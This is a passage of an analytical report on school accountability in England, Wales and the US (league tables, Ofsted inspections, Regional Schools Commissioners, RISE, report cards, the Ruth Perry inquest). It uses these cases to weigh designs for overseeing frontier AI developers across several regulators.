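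The reform tested publicity more than a fixed threshold. Welsh officials still collected every school's results and challenged weak schools about them, and inspections changed little. Parents lost an easy way to compare schools, but the effect was no larger where schools had more local competitors, so Burgess and colleagues suspect that public embarrassment mattered more than parents' choices.

### Schools that narrowly failed an inspection

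Publicity was also a large part of the consequences for English schools that failed an Ofsted inspection. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, examined 5,124 inspections of secondary schools between 2002–03 and 2008–09, of which 521 ended in failure. Inspectors gave each school 19 to 65 separate grades and then an overall verdict, but no fixed formula determined the verdict from the grades. Allen and Burgess estimated the formula that best predicted the verdicts from the grades and used it to rank schools by how close they came to failing.

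In about a tenth of inspections, the separate grades did not determine the verdict, and some schools passed while others with similar grades failed. Because inspectors were inconsistent, which of these schools failed was close to random. Allen and Burgess's preferred comparison started with the 200 narrowest failures and the 200 narrowest passes, of which 314 had the necessary data. Two years after the visit, failing had raised exam results by 0.10 of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.15. That is one grade better in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects.

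The timing fits the idea that the failing grade caused the improvement. GCSE courses last two years, so a school could do little for pupils already halfway through, and the gain in the first year was only about half as large. Results in English and maths also rose, so schools had not merely moved pupils onto easier courses. But lower-ability pupils gained little, which is a poor outcome for an intervention aimed at failing schools.

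Schools that narrowly failed got a "notice to improve". Ofsted announced the verdict publicly, sent an inspector back after six to eight months and fully reinspected the school after about a year. The schools received no automatic extra money and kept control of their own affairs. Schools that failed badly were treated more harshly and may have responded differently. A very bad report could also drive away pupils and good teachers, making the school worse.

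Inspectors may not have been assigned to schools entirely at random either. Allen and Burgess describe a "taxi rank" in which the next free inspector took the next school. In the later period that Bokhove and colleagues studied, Ofsted sent permanent inspectors to weaker schools more often. If it already did so before 2009, the schools that narrowly failed may have had problems that Allen and Burgess could not observe. Inspectors may also have chosen the overall verdict first and adjusted the separate grades to fit. Allen and Burgess found no single grade that always decided the verdict, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

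The study also cannot measure the effect of inspection itself, because Ofsted inspected every school. Allen and Burgess cite an earlier study by Rosenthal that looked at visits in general. It found that results dipped in the year of the visit, with no gain afterwards. Schools may lose time preparing for inspectors, and those that pass may have little reason to change.

### What inspectors add to the numbers

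Hussain (2015), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, used the timing of primary school inspections to separate the effect of failing from natural recovery. Some schools failed early in the school year, about eight months before their pupils took the national tests, while others failed only after the tests. Both groups were weak enough to fail, so any natural recovery should have been similar. Pupils in the early group did better on the tests, and Hussain found no evidence that their schools had inflated the scores by gaming.

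Failed schools had a strong incentive to game their results, as Hussain pointed out on LSE's blog, but Hussain argues that evaluators who look at what happens inside the classroom may discourage this. That is plausible, because an inspector can ask why several weak pupils have left, and staff who expect the question may be slower to push pupils out. Schools also had little time to rehearse, since they got at most two or three days' notice, according to Education Next's *The School Inspector Calls*. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussain reported that at least some of the gains lasted into the medium term, whereas gains from coaching alone would probably fade.

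Every school in the comparison was subject to inspection, so Hussain can't say how much gaming there would have been without it. The method also captures only a few months' response, and a school would need longer to change its courses or replace weak teachers.

The earlier version also addressed whether inspectors learn anything new. Ofsted's teams saw a school's test results before they visited, so they could have based their grades on those results and ignored what they observed. Hussain found that their ratings helped distinguish more effective schools from less effective ones even after allowing for the schools' usual observable characteristics. The inspectors were therefore adding information, but the finding doesn't establish how much weight a regulator should give their verdict when it conflicts with a numerical measure.

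*The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026), a study of secondary heads' careers, gives indirect support. It found that changes in the overall grade substantially affected heads' pay and how often they left state schools. The study compared staff in schools whose grade changed with staff in schools whose grade stayed the same, as an earlier paper from the project, *Public sector performance disclosure*, explains. Employers also responded separately to the grade for senior management, rather than to the inspection as one general score. This shows that employers believed the separate grades, but not that the grades were right. A school's grade can also change because the school did, so some heads may have left because of changes that inspectors only reported.

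Head teachers lost much more from a worse grade than they gained from a better one. This gives them a strong reason to fix serious problems, but also to hide them from inspectors. Managers at an AI developer could face the same choice if a bad report could end their careers.

### Comparing the effects

In pupil-level standard deviations, the effects are 0.23 for No Child Left Behind in fourth-grade maths, 0.09 for league tables and 0.10 for narrowly failing an inspection. These effects can't be used to rank the designs because they measure different things. The tables affected almost every school in Wales, while inspectors failed about one school in ten. If every failed school gained 0.10, the average across all inspected schools would rise by about 0.01.

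That calculation leaves out schools that improve because they fear failing. Allen and Burgess could not detect this effect because their comparison group, the schools that passed, had felt the same fear. Deming and colleagues mostly measured the effect of the threat of a bad rating rather than of the sanctions that followed one. Whether targets or inspections do more for the average school therefore depends heavily on how much the threat of inspection improves schools, which none of these studies of England measured.

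One study compares the two designs across countries. *Testing* (Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2024) used the results of two million pupils in 59 countries who took PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2000 and 2015. It followed each country over time, so permanent differences such as culture could not explain the results. In countries with low or medium scores, more standardised testing went with higher achievement, but more internal reporting and monitoring of teachers did not. The summary of an earlier version, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, counted inspectorates as part of that monitoring. It also reported that pupils improved when countries introduced external comparisons of schools or pupils, especially where results had been poor.

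This favours testing, but it is weak evidence against English-style inspection. The monitoring category combined inspectorates with other ways of checking on teachers, and inspectorates themselves vary widely. Allen and Burgess describe a range from advisers who help schools improve to formal judges whose verdicts carry high stakes, and they put Ofsted firmly among the judges. An average over many countries could easily hide a gain from public failing grades. Countries that expand testing may also change their curriculum or improve teacher training, and a study of national averages can't fully separate the effects of these reforms.

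### How pupils can gain while schools cheat

The evidence that targets raise achievement is compatible with the evidence of altered answer sheets and inflated scores, because a school can teach more maths and also coach its pupils for the exam. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores on a high-stakes test rise by 0.6 of a standard deviation, of which 0.2 comes from learning, 0.3 from coaching and 0.1 from falsified answers. A researcher using a separate low-stakes test would find the real gain of 0.2, while one looking for gaming would find that the other two thirds of the reported gain came from coaching and falsified answers.

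Chicago probably had such a mixture. Dee and Jacob describe an earlier study by Jacob, which found that after the city introduced its accountability policy, its maths and reading scores rose faster than those in other large cities in the region. However, younger pupils did not make similar gains on a low-stakes state exam, and schools placed more children in special education.

Both kinds of evidence also show more improvement in maths than in reading. Dee and Jacob found clear gains in maths but no reliable gains in reading, and Kentucky's reading gains barely carried over to the national test. Schools may have more influence over maths, since children learn much of their reading at home.

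Pressure can therefore improve organisations while making it harder to tell which of them have improved. A minister who wants better average results may accept some inflated scores in return for more learning. The problem matters more to a regulator who has to find the few dangerous organisations, because the regulator could end up trusting one that has learned to pass without becoming safe.

### Rare disasters

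These studies measure exam results and, in a few cases, college, earnings and heads' careers. None measures whether oversight prevented a rare disaster. Ofsted checks how schools protect children from abuse, for example, but a rise in GCSE grades doesn't show whether those checks work. The best study of failing grades covers only schools close to the pass mark, and the worst disasters may be more likely in schools far below it.

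Rare failures are also hard to study because comparing their rates takes a very large sample. Suppose one organisation in 1,000 has a disaster each year under one design and one in 2,000 under the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would have to observe about 47,000 organisations under each design for a year, or 94,000 in all. The United States has more than 90,000 public schools, so researchers could get nearly enough data from them in a year, but getting enough from five AI developers would take almost 19,000 years.

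## Case histories of overlapping regulators

Between 2014 and 2018, English schools were subject to both expert inspection and fixed thresholds. Ofsted inspected them, while a new group of regional officials could act on their exam results and send in their own advisers. The evidence about those years comes mostly from audits, testimony to Parliament and the government's reasons for ending the arrangement. It shows more about how two overseers interfere with each other than about whether pupils learned more.

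### The Regional Schools Commissioners

In 2014, local councils oversaw 17,300 of England's 21,500 state schools. The other 4,200 were academies, which answered directly to the education secretary. That September the Department for Education appointed eight Regional Schools Commissioners, civil servants who each covered part of the country and could intervene in weak academies. From July 2015 they also decided which underperforming council schools should become academies and who should run them, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The role of Regional Schools Commissioners* (2016).

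A commissioner could intervene in a school if it received a poor Ofsted grade or if its exam results fell below a minimum called the floor standard. In a reply that the House of Commons Education Committee published in April 2016, the government said commissioners intervened only where results or an Ofsted judgement showed underperformance. A new law was also extending intervention to "coasting" schools, whose results were above the floor but mediocre for several years. Commissioners could leave a coasting school alone if they thought it had a good enough plan.

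The National Audit Office's *Academies and maintained schools* (2014), completed as the commissioners were starting work, shows why two triggers seemed sensible, since each could in principle catch what the other missed. A problem might not show up in exam results until as much as seven years after pupils joined a school. Inspectors looked at more than exams, but Ofsted had not visited 2,969 schools, or 15 per cent, for over four years.

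Neither guaranteed action, though. The auditors found that 34 of the council-run schools Ofsted had rated "inadequate" in August 2013 were still inadequate a year later, with no record that the department had formally intervened. The department also didn't know which interventions worked, although it and its partners were spending at least £382 million a year on oversight. Of 129 weak schools that received a formal intervention, 48 per cent had improved by their next inspection, compared with 59 per cent of schools that received none. The auditors warned against concluding that it was better to do nothing, and officials may well have intervened where the problems were worst.

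### Double visits and conflicting messages

The commissioners denied that they were inspecting schools. Pank Patel, the commissioner for the West Midlands, told the committee that the visits were meant to hold schools to account and advise them, but schools found the difference hard to see. Nigel Genders, the Church of England's chief education officer, described schools that were visited separately by a commissioner, a broker and Ofsted and heard something slightly different from each. Ian Comfort, who ran a chain of academies, knew of several cases in which an education adviser had visited within a week or so of Ofsted and sometimes reached a different conclusion. Sean Harford, a senior Ofsted official, accepted that a struggling school could find this confusing.

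The government replied that commissioners already coordinated their visits with Ofsted "as a matter of course". Neither side gave a count of double visits, and people who run schools have their own reasons to want fewer visits. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) later gave the complaint some support. It found confusion about the two roles and noted that the national schools commissioner, who managed the other eight commissioners, had acknowledged that the visits could appear to duplicate inspections.

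Standards also seemed to differ between regions. Jon Coles, whose trust ran schools in several of them, said that one commissioner had wanted to visit a school the trust wasn't worried about, while others showed little interest in a school it was worried about. One Church of England diocese learned that it would need a partner to take over a school with significant weaknesses, but not to take over a far more troubled school in special measures.

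The government replied that the triggers were the same everywhere. That could be true without contradicting the complaints, because the floor standard determined when a commissioner could act, and the commissioner still decided whether and how to act. A fixed threshold makes decisions consistent only if the response is fixed too. Frank Green, the first national commissioner, estimated that the work was 80 per cent rules and 20 per cent the individual commissioner's approach.

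The commissioners' own targets included the share of schools in their region that were academies. Since they also decided whether weak schools should become academies, the committee called this a conflict of interest and recommended dropping the target. Goodhart's law applies to overseers too, because a regulator judged by how many interventions it makes has a reason to intervene regardless of the condition of the organisation it oversees.

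Relations between the two bodies were sometimes poor. In February 2016 David Carter, Green's successor, claimed that the commissioners had a "broader picture" of schools than Ofsted's most senior inspectors. The chief inspector, Michael Wilshaw, responded the following week by calling them "faceless" government agents who lacked independence, as Tes reported in *Sir Michael Wilshaw hits back at ‘faceless’ schools commissioners* (2016). Ofsted told the committee that its regional directors met regularly with the commissioners they had good working relationships with, which suggests that they met the others less. The committee wanted the commissioners' regions to match Ofsted's, but the government refused, arguing that working across boundaries spread good ideas.

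Even with so many overseers, it was not always clear who was responsible for a problem. Councils were responsible for protecting children in every school, but the Education Funding Agency managed the agreements that set out academies' child safety duties. Northamptonshire County Council complained that when someone referred a concern to the agency, there was no mechanism for telling the council or the commissioner what had happened. The council called this "dangerous and nonsensical".

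Overlap also left gaps in coverage. By August 2017, 296 schools had gone ten years or more without an Ofsted inspection, because the law exempted schools graded outstanding. Both Ofsted and the commissioners concentrated on schools that already looked weak, so a second overseer did little for a school that had declined unnoticed since its last good report.

### England's change of trigger

In May 2018 Damian Hinds, then education secretary, promised head teachers an end to the "spectre" of multiple inspections. Only Ofsted should go into schools to inspect, according to the Department for Education's announcement of his speech. Under the department's *Principles for a clear and simple accountability system* (2018), the government would force a school to become an academy, change its leaders or move to another trust because of poor education only if Ofsted had judged it inadequate. The government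 reasoned that such a large change needed the soundest possible evidence, and that "data alone cannot tell the whole story".

The Department for Education at first planned to keep one exam standard, which would trigger an offer of help rather than a sanction. By January 2019 it wanted to drop that too. Its consultation paper *Identifying schools for support* (2019) proposed offering help to every school that Ofsted graded "requires improvement". Exam results arrived every year, but they did not explain what was wrong, and infant schools had no published results. The department also considered using results and grades together, but rejected this as too complicated and less transparent.

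It admitted that a school could decline between inspections, but said Ofsted would still use exam results to decide which schools to visit early. Bad results could therefore lead to an earlier inspection, but could not by themselves end a school's independence.

The Department for Education reported in May 2019 that the consultation had drawn 267 responses, with about 82 per cent supporting each of the two main changes. Some respondents wrote that the floor and coasting standards cast a "shadow of fear" over schools. But 45 per cent of the responses came from head teachers, who had most to gain from removing the standards. Even so, 28 per cent of respondents saw disadvantages. The result shows that the change was popular with the people it affected, but it does not show that weak schools would get help sooner. The department abolished both standards from September 2019.

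Relying on one trigger made the system clearer and put more pressure on that trigger. Freedman argues that dropping exam results was meant to relieve school leaders but inevitably made inspections matter more. In 2022 the government went further by redefining a coasting school as one with two "requires improvement" grades in a row, making such schools eligible for forced changes. Ofsted warned that schools might turn to short-term fixes to avoid a second such grade. The government had brought back a formula, this time one that counted inspection grades, which again gave schools a reason to game the system.

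It would be hard to tell from later exam results whether the 2019 change helped pupils, because the pandemic began within a year.

### How RISE teams choose schools

The RISE (regional improvement for standards and excellence) teams, which succeeded the commissioners' advisers, began work with schools in 2025. According to the Department for Education's *Regional improvement for standards and excellence (RISE)*, the teams offer general help to all schools and targeted intervention to some, using advisers who have improved schools themselves. The targeted intervention is compulsory and is for schools that Ofsted has identified as needing to improve, according to the department's *Regional Improvement for Standards and Excellence (RISE) School Improvement Grant*. The first 32 schools joined in February 2025 and another 187 that summer, according to the department's *RISE programme*. They were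 "stuck" schools, which had received two weak grades in a row.

Exam results nearly became a trigger again that autumn. The department said that Ofsted "should remain the principal trigger", but that RISE teams would also begin "informal engagement" with schools whose results were low. For *The pitfalls of RISE teams’ new ‘low attainer’ push*, Schools Week asked FFT Education Datalab how many schools this might affect. Datalab found 277 secondary schools with a Progress 8 score below −0.5 in each of the past three years. The old floor standard for secondary schools was also −0.5, but a school could fall below it after one bad year. Of the 277 schools, 59 per cent were among the most disadvantaged fifth in England.

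The old objections also came up again. Jeremy Spencer, who runs a trust in Cheshire, asked whose advice would take precedence if RISE teams and Ofsted disagreed. Sam Henson of the National Governance Association worried that schools under pressure to improve quickly might exclude vulnerable pupils. The department also could not calculate Progress 8 for 2025–26, because the pupils reaching their GCSEs had missed their primary school tests during the pandemic.

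On 3 December 2026, ministers abandoned the plan to force the lowest-attaining schools into the RISE programme. Dyson (2026) reports in *Low-attaining schools won't be forced into RISE scheme* that extended support for these schools will be voluntary. Low exam results can therefore lead to an offer of help, roughly as the government intended in 2018, while compulsory intervention still depends on inspection.

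It is too early to say whether RISE works. Nearly 400 stuck schools entered the programme in its first year, and many have since fallen below the expected standards in Ofsted inspections, according to Tes' *RISE schools fall short on Ofsted standards* (2026). These schools were struggling when they joined, so a fair test would compare them with similar schools that got no help. Early relations seem better than under the commissioners. In the Department for Education's *RISE targeted intervention process evaluation interim report 2*, trusts and other bodies responsible for the schools said most had reacted positively to being selected, though head teachers, who answer to these bodies, might describe their reaction differently.

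### What a second overseer adds

The hypothetical inspectors described earlier catch 70 per cent of unsafe organisations and wrongly flag 15 per cent of safe ones. If two regulators have those error rates, make independent errors and can each act alone, both miss an unsafe organisation 9 per cent of the time (0.3²). Like the paired inspectors, they catch 91 per cent of unsafe organisations and wrongly flag about 28 per cent of safe ones. If both have to object, they catch 49 per cent of unsafe organisations and wrongly flag about 2 per cent of safe ones. England before 2018 was closer to the first rule, since either a low grade or low results could bring in a commissioner. We would expect such a system to find more failing schools, but also to intervene in more schools that were sound.

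Real regulators' errors are rarely independent. Inspectors with the same training learn to look for and overlook the same things. Shared data has a similar effect. Ofsted's teams saw a school's exam results before they visited, and the commissioners read Ofsted's reports before deciding what to do, so a mistake in Ofsted's assessment could easily carry over into the commissioners'.

In a simple model of this, the second regulator repeats the first regulator's verdict in some share of cases and judges the rest independently.

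| How often the second regulator repeats the first | Either can act: unsafe caught | Either can act: safe wrongly flagged | Both must object: unsafe caught | Both must object: safe wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 91% | 28% | 49% | 2% |
| Half the time | 80.5% | 21% | 59.5% | 9% |
| Always | 70% | 15% | 70% | 15% |

When the second regulator repeats the first one's decision half the time, each rule loses half its advantage. Letting either regulator act raises the share of unsafe organisations caught by 10.5 percentage points instead of 21. Requiring both to object cuts false alarms by about 6 points instead of 13. Each rule's drawbacks also shrink, because the second regulator changes fewer decisions. If it always repeats the first, the second visit adds expense without changing any decisions.

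Shared errors also make officials far too confident if they treat a second regulator's objection as independent confirmation of the first. If a tenth of organisations are unsafe and one regulator objects to an organisation, there is a 34 per cent chance that it is unsafe. A second, independent objection raises the chance to 71 per cent. If the second regulator repeats the first half the time, its objection raises the chance to only 43 per cent.

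Using different kinds of evidence helps, because a teacher who alters answer sheets does not also win over an inspector by doing so. But different checks can still fail at the same time. During the pandemic, Ofsted paused its inspections, and pupils missed two years of national tests at the end of primary school. If the floor standard had still existed, there would have been no new primary test results to apply it to while inspections were paused.

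### Who oversees frontier AI developers

At least six public authorities had some role in overseeing frontier AI developers in December 2026. They differed in what they knew and in what they could make a company do.

| Authority | Role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can demand information and test models, and the Commission can fine developers | Covers models offered in the EU, and its enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |
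| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release | Depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department | Tests models and develops standards | Works mainly through voluntary agreements |
| California | Receives reports of serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek penalties | Its frontier AI law mostly requires disclosure |
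| New York | Will receive incident reports through a new office in its financial regulator | Its frontier AI law is due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices | Has a general consumer protection mandate, with no specific duty to judge whether a model is safe |

Regulators overlap most clearly in incident reporting. A developer that loses control of a model may have to report it to the EU, California and, from January, New York. California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, so the company could file in New York before it understood what had happened and in California afterwards. This is a minor problem that a shared form would mostly solve. The British and American institutes also test for similar dangers. They have sometimes tested the same model together, which saves work but makes their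 results less independent.

The sharpest conflict is between the federal government and the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. One of the six authorities could therefore help weaken the powers of two others, whereas Wilshaw and Carter argued only about whose view of a school was broader.

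The largest gap is between expertise and power. The British and American institutes specialise in testing models but can't order a developer to do anything, while California and New York can seek penalties but have much less experience of testing. In England, Ofsted can't take over a school either, but its worst grades lead to a decision by someone who can. No comparable rule obliges California or the Federal Trade Commission to act when a government institute finds a dangerous ability in a model. They might not even learn of the result, much as Northamptonshire could not find out what had happened to its concerns about academies. None of the six regularly inspects a whole company, so an unsafe culture could go unnoticed if every required document was in order.

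### Overlap or a lead body

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Having several regulators protects against this only if each can at least open an investigation without the others' consent. A company then has to win over all of them, whereas it needs to win over only one if they must all agree before acting.

The commissioners' history partly supports this argument. Their managers had set them a target for creating academies, and they answered to ministers who wanted more of them. Ofsted had no such target and could judge a school without deciding who should run it. A single body with both jobs might have had an incentive to fail more schools. Similarly, a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may pressure its own testing institute, but would find a foreign regulator harder to influence.

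The calculation also shows that overlap exposes more safe developers to wrongful action. If the four authorities with legal powers (the EU, California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission) each had the inspectors' error rates and acted alone, with independent errors, they would together catch 99 per cent of unsafe developers. But 48 per cent of safe developers would face wrongful action from at least one authority. People who fear an irreversible disaster may accept that, but they should still worry that a developer has less reason to be careful if it expects some regulator to accuse it whatever it does.

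A lead regulator would give a developer one set of demands and the public one body to hold responsible. England tried a version of this for academy trusts that spanned several regions, by naming one commissioner as each trust's main contact. The committee asked Green whether familiarity with these trusts made commissioners lenient. Green thought it probably made them "harder and harsher", but few regulators would admit to being lenient, and Green offered no figures.

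The burden on the organisation was the main complaint in England, but it matters less for AI. A week of visits takes a primary school head away from running the school, whereas a frontier developer can hire lawyers to deal with each regulator. The regulators' shortage of skilled staff matters more. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared how nine mostly American systems for auditing high-risk industries divide the work. Public bodies did more of it themselves where the potential harm was severe, the risks were uncertain and the information was sensitive, as in aviation. The researchers concluded that governments should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff. They did not measure which system worked best, and they call their staffing figures rough. But if the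 figures are even roughly right, six authorities could not each build a full testing team without competing for the same people.

Sharing one team would make better use of those people, but its mistakes would spread to everyone who relied on it. Stein and colleagues want AI safety institutes to promote common standards such as Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Common tools make results easier to compare, but a flaw in a widely used test could mislead regulators in London, Washington and Brussels at the same time. A regulator could reduce that risk cheaply by having a small second team design its own tests and reach a verdict before seeing the first team's results.

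No single body could lead everywhere, because neither the EU nor California will leave its enforcement to the other. Within one jurisdiction, the English experience supports having a single body schedule visits and decide on sanctions, since most of the complaints were about contradictory instructions and uncertainty over who was in charge. It is much weaker evidence against letting several bodies look for problems, because the commissioners' advisers may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with Ofsted, and the testimony about conflicting messages does not show who was right.

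## Surveys and inquiries on whether oversight is accepted

Ministers ended the commissioners' visits to English schools largely because schools objected to them, although nobody had shown that the visits were ineffective. An overseer therefore needs accuracy and also legitimacy, which means that those it oversees and the public accept that it has the right to judge and does so fairly.

A fair procedure helps make oversight acceptable by letting people see the evidence against them and answer it before the decision. Competence matters too, because people resist a verdict from someone who doesn't understand their work. An overseer can also have a democratic mandate, meaning elected politicians gave it its powers and can take them away. Ofsted has had a mandate from Parliament since 1992, but a mandate doesn't ensure that inspectors are courteous or correct.

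Acceptance of oversight is useful because staff who expect fair treatment are more likely to show inspectors embarrassing documents. But it is a poor goal on its own, since leniency may be what makes an overseer popular.

### The death of Ruth Perry

Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading on 15 and 16 November 2022. It had previously graded the school outstanding. The inspectors judged teaching, behaviour, pupils' personal development and the early years to be good, but found weaknesses in how the school kept children safe. They therefore graded its leadership inadequate, which made the overall grade inadequate too. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, died by suicide on 8 January 2023, before Ofsted published the report.

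In December 2023 the senior coroner for Berkshire, Heidi Connor, concluded that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to the death of the head teacher Ruth Perry, and that parts of it had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity. Coroners in England must write to public bodies when they see a risk of further deaths. In her report, Connor wrote that Ofsted had almost no training or published policy on what inspectors should do when a school leader showed distress. Heads had no clear way to raise a concern during a visit, and they had to keep the result confidential during the long wait for publication. She was also concerned that a school with good grades in everything except child safety got the same label as one that was failing throughout.

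An inquest examines one death, so it can't show how often inspections do serious harm, and it wasn't Connor's job to decide whether the grade was right. But the lack of training and of a route for complaints affected every school that Ofsted visited. Inspectors returned to Caversham in June 2023 and graded it good, which supports the view that the earlier label gave too little information about how quickly the school could fix its problems.

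Ofsted apologised, and Martyn Oliver, who became chief inspector in January 2024, accepted the coroner's findings and paused inspections while inspectors had mental health training. Ofsted also wrote a policy on when to pause a visit, and allowed heads to discuss a result with colleagues, family and advisers before publication. The Commons Library's *Ofsted* (2024), a briefing for MPs, lists the "Big Listen", a large public consultation, among the reforms that followed. Christine Gilbert, a former chief inspector, reviewed how Ofsted had handled the death. Ofsted then agreed to pay for independent research on its reforms, according to its terms of reference for that work (2025).

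One remedy was a telephone line that Ofsted set up for school leaders, which had received 550 calls by July 2026. The line is hard to assess because Ofsted did not record how many callers were in distress, according to Chantler-Hicks (2026) in *Ofsted doesn't know which helpline calls relate to wellbeing*.

### From one grade to a report card

In September 2024 the government abolished the overall grade for state schools. Inspectors kept grading separate areas on the old four-point scale until report cards began in November 2025. The cards treat child safety separately, as a standard that a school either meets or does not. Ofsted's *Pakefield Primary School* (2026), a report card from February, states that the school meets the safety standards and explains what inspectors look for when judging this.

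Under this format, parents at Caversham would have seen a safety failure beside a row of good results. But the card changes what outsiders read more than what happens to the school, because a serious failing can still put a school in a category of concern and lead to the head losing their job.

Ministers had promised that the cards would give "nuanced and granular" information. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that inspectors had judged only 5 per cent of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses. Some schools may be of similar quality throughout, and a scale on which most grades fall in the middle will produce few mixed cards. But the figure also fits the halo effect that Ofsted suspected in its lesson study. If a halo effect is the cause, the separate grades make inspectors' judgements look more detailed than they are.

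### What schools said about the new inspections

Ofsted hired IFF Research, a social research agency, to survey schools, nurseries and colleges after their inspections. The interim findings, published in October 2026, cover inspections between January and April that year. Ofsted (2026) reported that more than six in ten respondents said the inspection would help them improve, and 88 per cent agreed that inspectors had treated them respectfully. Oliver said the results showed that Ofsted was "on the right track".

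Yet almost nine in ten schools said inspection had harmed staff wellbeing (Chantler-Hicks 2026, *Nine in 10 schools report negative Ofsted wellbeing impact*). Much of the apparent contradiction comes from who answered. IFF received 253 responses from schools, 384 from nurseries and other early years providers, and 57 from colleges and training providers, so schools supplied little more than a third of the answers behind the headline figures. In *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection*, former inspectors Richards and Norris picked out the few results that IFF gave for schools alone.

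| Subject | All respondents | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to mental wellbeing | About 40% said "a fair amount" or "a lot" | 48% said the same |
| Workload | 55% found it manageable and 27% did not | 50% did not find it manageable |
| Local context | 72% agreed that the inspection took account of it | 53% of secondary schools did not agree |
| Report card | 81% said it accurately described what it is like to be a pupil or child there | 31% said it was inaccurate |

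If IFF gave every response equal weight, only about 35 per cent of the nurseries and colleges reported "a fair amount" or "a lot" of harm. Ofsted's release gives no separate figure for schools that expected to improve, so it is unclear whether most schools expected to. Richards and Norris have campaigned for a different system of inspection and chose the least flattering results, but their complaint about pooling is fair because a school has more at stake in a grade than many of the other respondents.

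The sample is also thin. Some 73 per cent of schools did not complete the survey, which implies that IFF approached about 940. With 253 random responses, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about six points either way, but the missing schools are a bigger problem. If none of them had suffered any harm, the share reporting some harm would fall from nearly 90 per cent to about 24, and the share reporting "a fair amount" or "a lot" would fall from 48 per cent to 13, which would still be a lot of schools. If all of them had suffered badly, the two shares would be 97 and 86 per cent. Both extremes are very unlikely. Angry heads may have been keener to reply, or the most exhausted may have ignored the survey.

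The head teachers' union NAHT had a say in the survey questions, so it seems unlikely that Ofsted slanted them in its own favour. IFF will publish results for the full first year in 2027.

Unions have gathered more alarming figures by weaker methods. In NAHT's *Over half of school leaders say they may quit*, 52 per cent of respondents said they were considering leaving their post sooner than planned after an inspection. The union runs the survey and leaders choose whether to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about the average head. Those considering leaving also may not leave. *New Ofsted framework has increased workload, say inspectors* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that three in five full-time inspectors said the new system had increased the burden on them, although around half thought the quality of inspections had improved.

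Respondents could find inspectors polite and still find inspection harmful. This suggests that better manners, which were most of what Ofsted could change quickly, did not remove the fear of what a bad grade would do. ASCL, the other large union of school leaders, called the wellbeing figure an alarm bell but added that its members "fully accept the need for an independent inspection system". Their objections are to the procedure and the consequences.

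### Ministers, unions and parents

The education secretary, Lucy Powell, made similar criticisms, calling the system "high stakes and low trust" and "a tick-box exercise", according to the Education Policy Institute's *We may have another opportunity to get school inspection right*. She promised significant changes less than a year after the relaunch. By October she had asked Ofsted to go "back to the drawing board", as Roberts (2026) put it in *Is Ofsted on the brink and is there a way back?*.

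That month ASCL's council passed a vote of no confidence in Ofsted's leadership. It also agreed to ask members whether to hold an indicative ballot on industrial action (Whittaker, 2026, *ASCL council passes no confidence vote in Ofsted's leadership*). Days later the National Education Union, the largest teaching union, said that Oliver should go. The Conservatives accused Powell of undermining the chief inspector. Powell denied this and said publicly that she had confidence in Oliver (Tes, 2026, *Powell rejects claim that she ‘undermined’ Ofsted boss*).

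In November, Powell told MPs that the consequences of inspection "need to change", as Tes' *Powell* (2026) reported. *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported that Oliver said some reforms could happen "really quickly" and others would probably wait until September 2027, but that neither had confirmed a timetable. The changes were still "due soon" when Ofsted published its annual report on 3 December.

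A mandate lets voters' representatives correct an overseer that is doing its job badly, and also gives the people under inspection someone to lobby. Teachers' unions may well be right about the harm to their members, but a few rich AI companies could lobby in the same way to weaken an inspectorate that had only been strict. A regulator can guard against this by publishing its evidence, so that outsiders can tell whether a minister is fixing a fault or giving in to pressure.

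Parents have been less hostile to the reforms. When the government ended the overall grade, it cited polling in which 77 per cent of parents supported moving to report cards. When YouGov later showed parents the new design on Ofsted's behalf, 67 per cent preferred it to the old reports and 15 per cent preferred the old ones. Most also found it easy to understand. These results show that parents like having more detail, but not whether they trust the grades or how much detail they would give up to reduce the strain on teachers.

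### Whether people accept a fixed line

A fixed threshold avoids some of these problems. A school knows the target in advance, no inspector sits in on lessons, and a head who thinks the school's figure is wrong can point out the error, as principals could under No Child Left Behind.

The American law also began with unusually strong support in Congress. The House of Representatives passed the final version by 381 votes to 41 and the Senate by 87 to 10. In a 2012 Gallup poll, however, 29 per cent of Americans said the law had made education worse, 16 per cent said it had made it better, and 38 per cent saw little difference. By then the target was close to 100 per cent, and the Obama administration had begun to excuse states from it in return for reforms it favoured. More than 40 states eventually got such waivers. The waivers restored officials' discretion, with less open debate than Congress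 had given the original rule. Congress replaced the law in 2015, again by large majorities.

One lasting complaint was that the line penalised schools for their intake. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pass mark is 60 and two schools each raise every pupil's score by ten points in a year. At the first, 80 per cent of pupils started the year on 50 or more and so now pass, compared with only 45 per cent at the second. If the target is a 70 per cent pass rate, the second school faces sanctions although it taught its pupils just as much. Measuring progress would treat the two equally, but officials would then have to decide how much progress is enough and whether to expect less where pupils are poor. Either way, someone has to choose the line, and checking the arithmetic can't settle objections to that choice.

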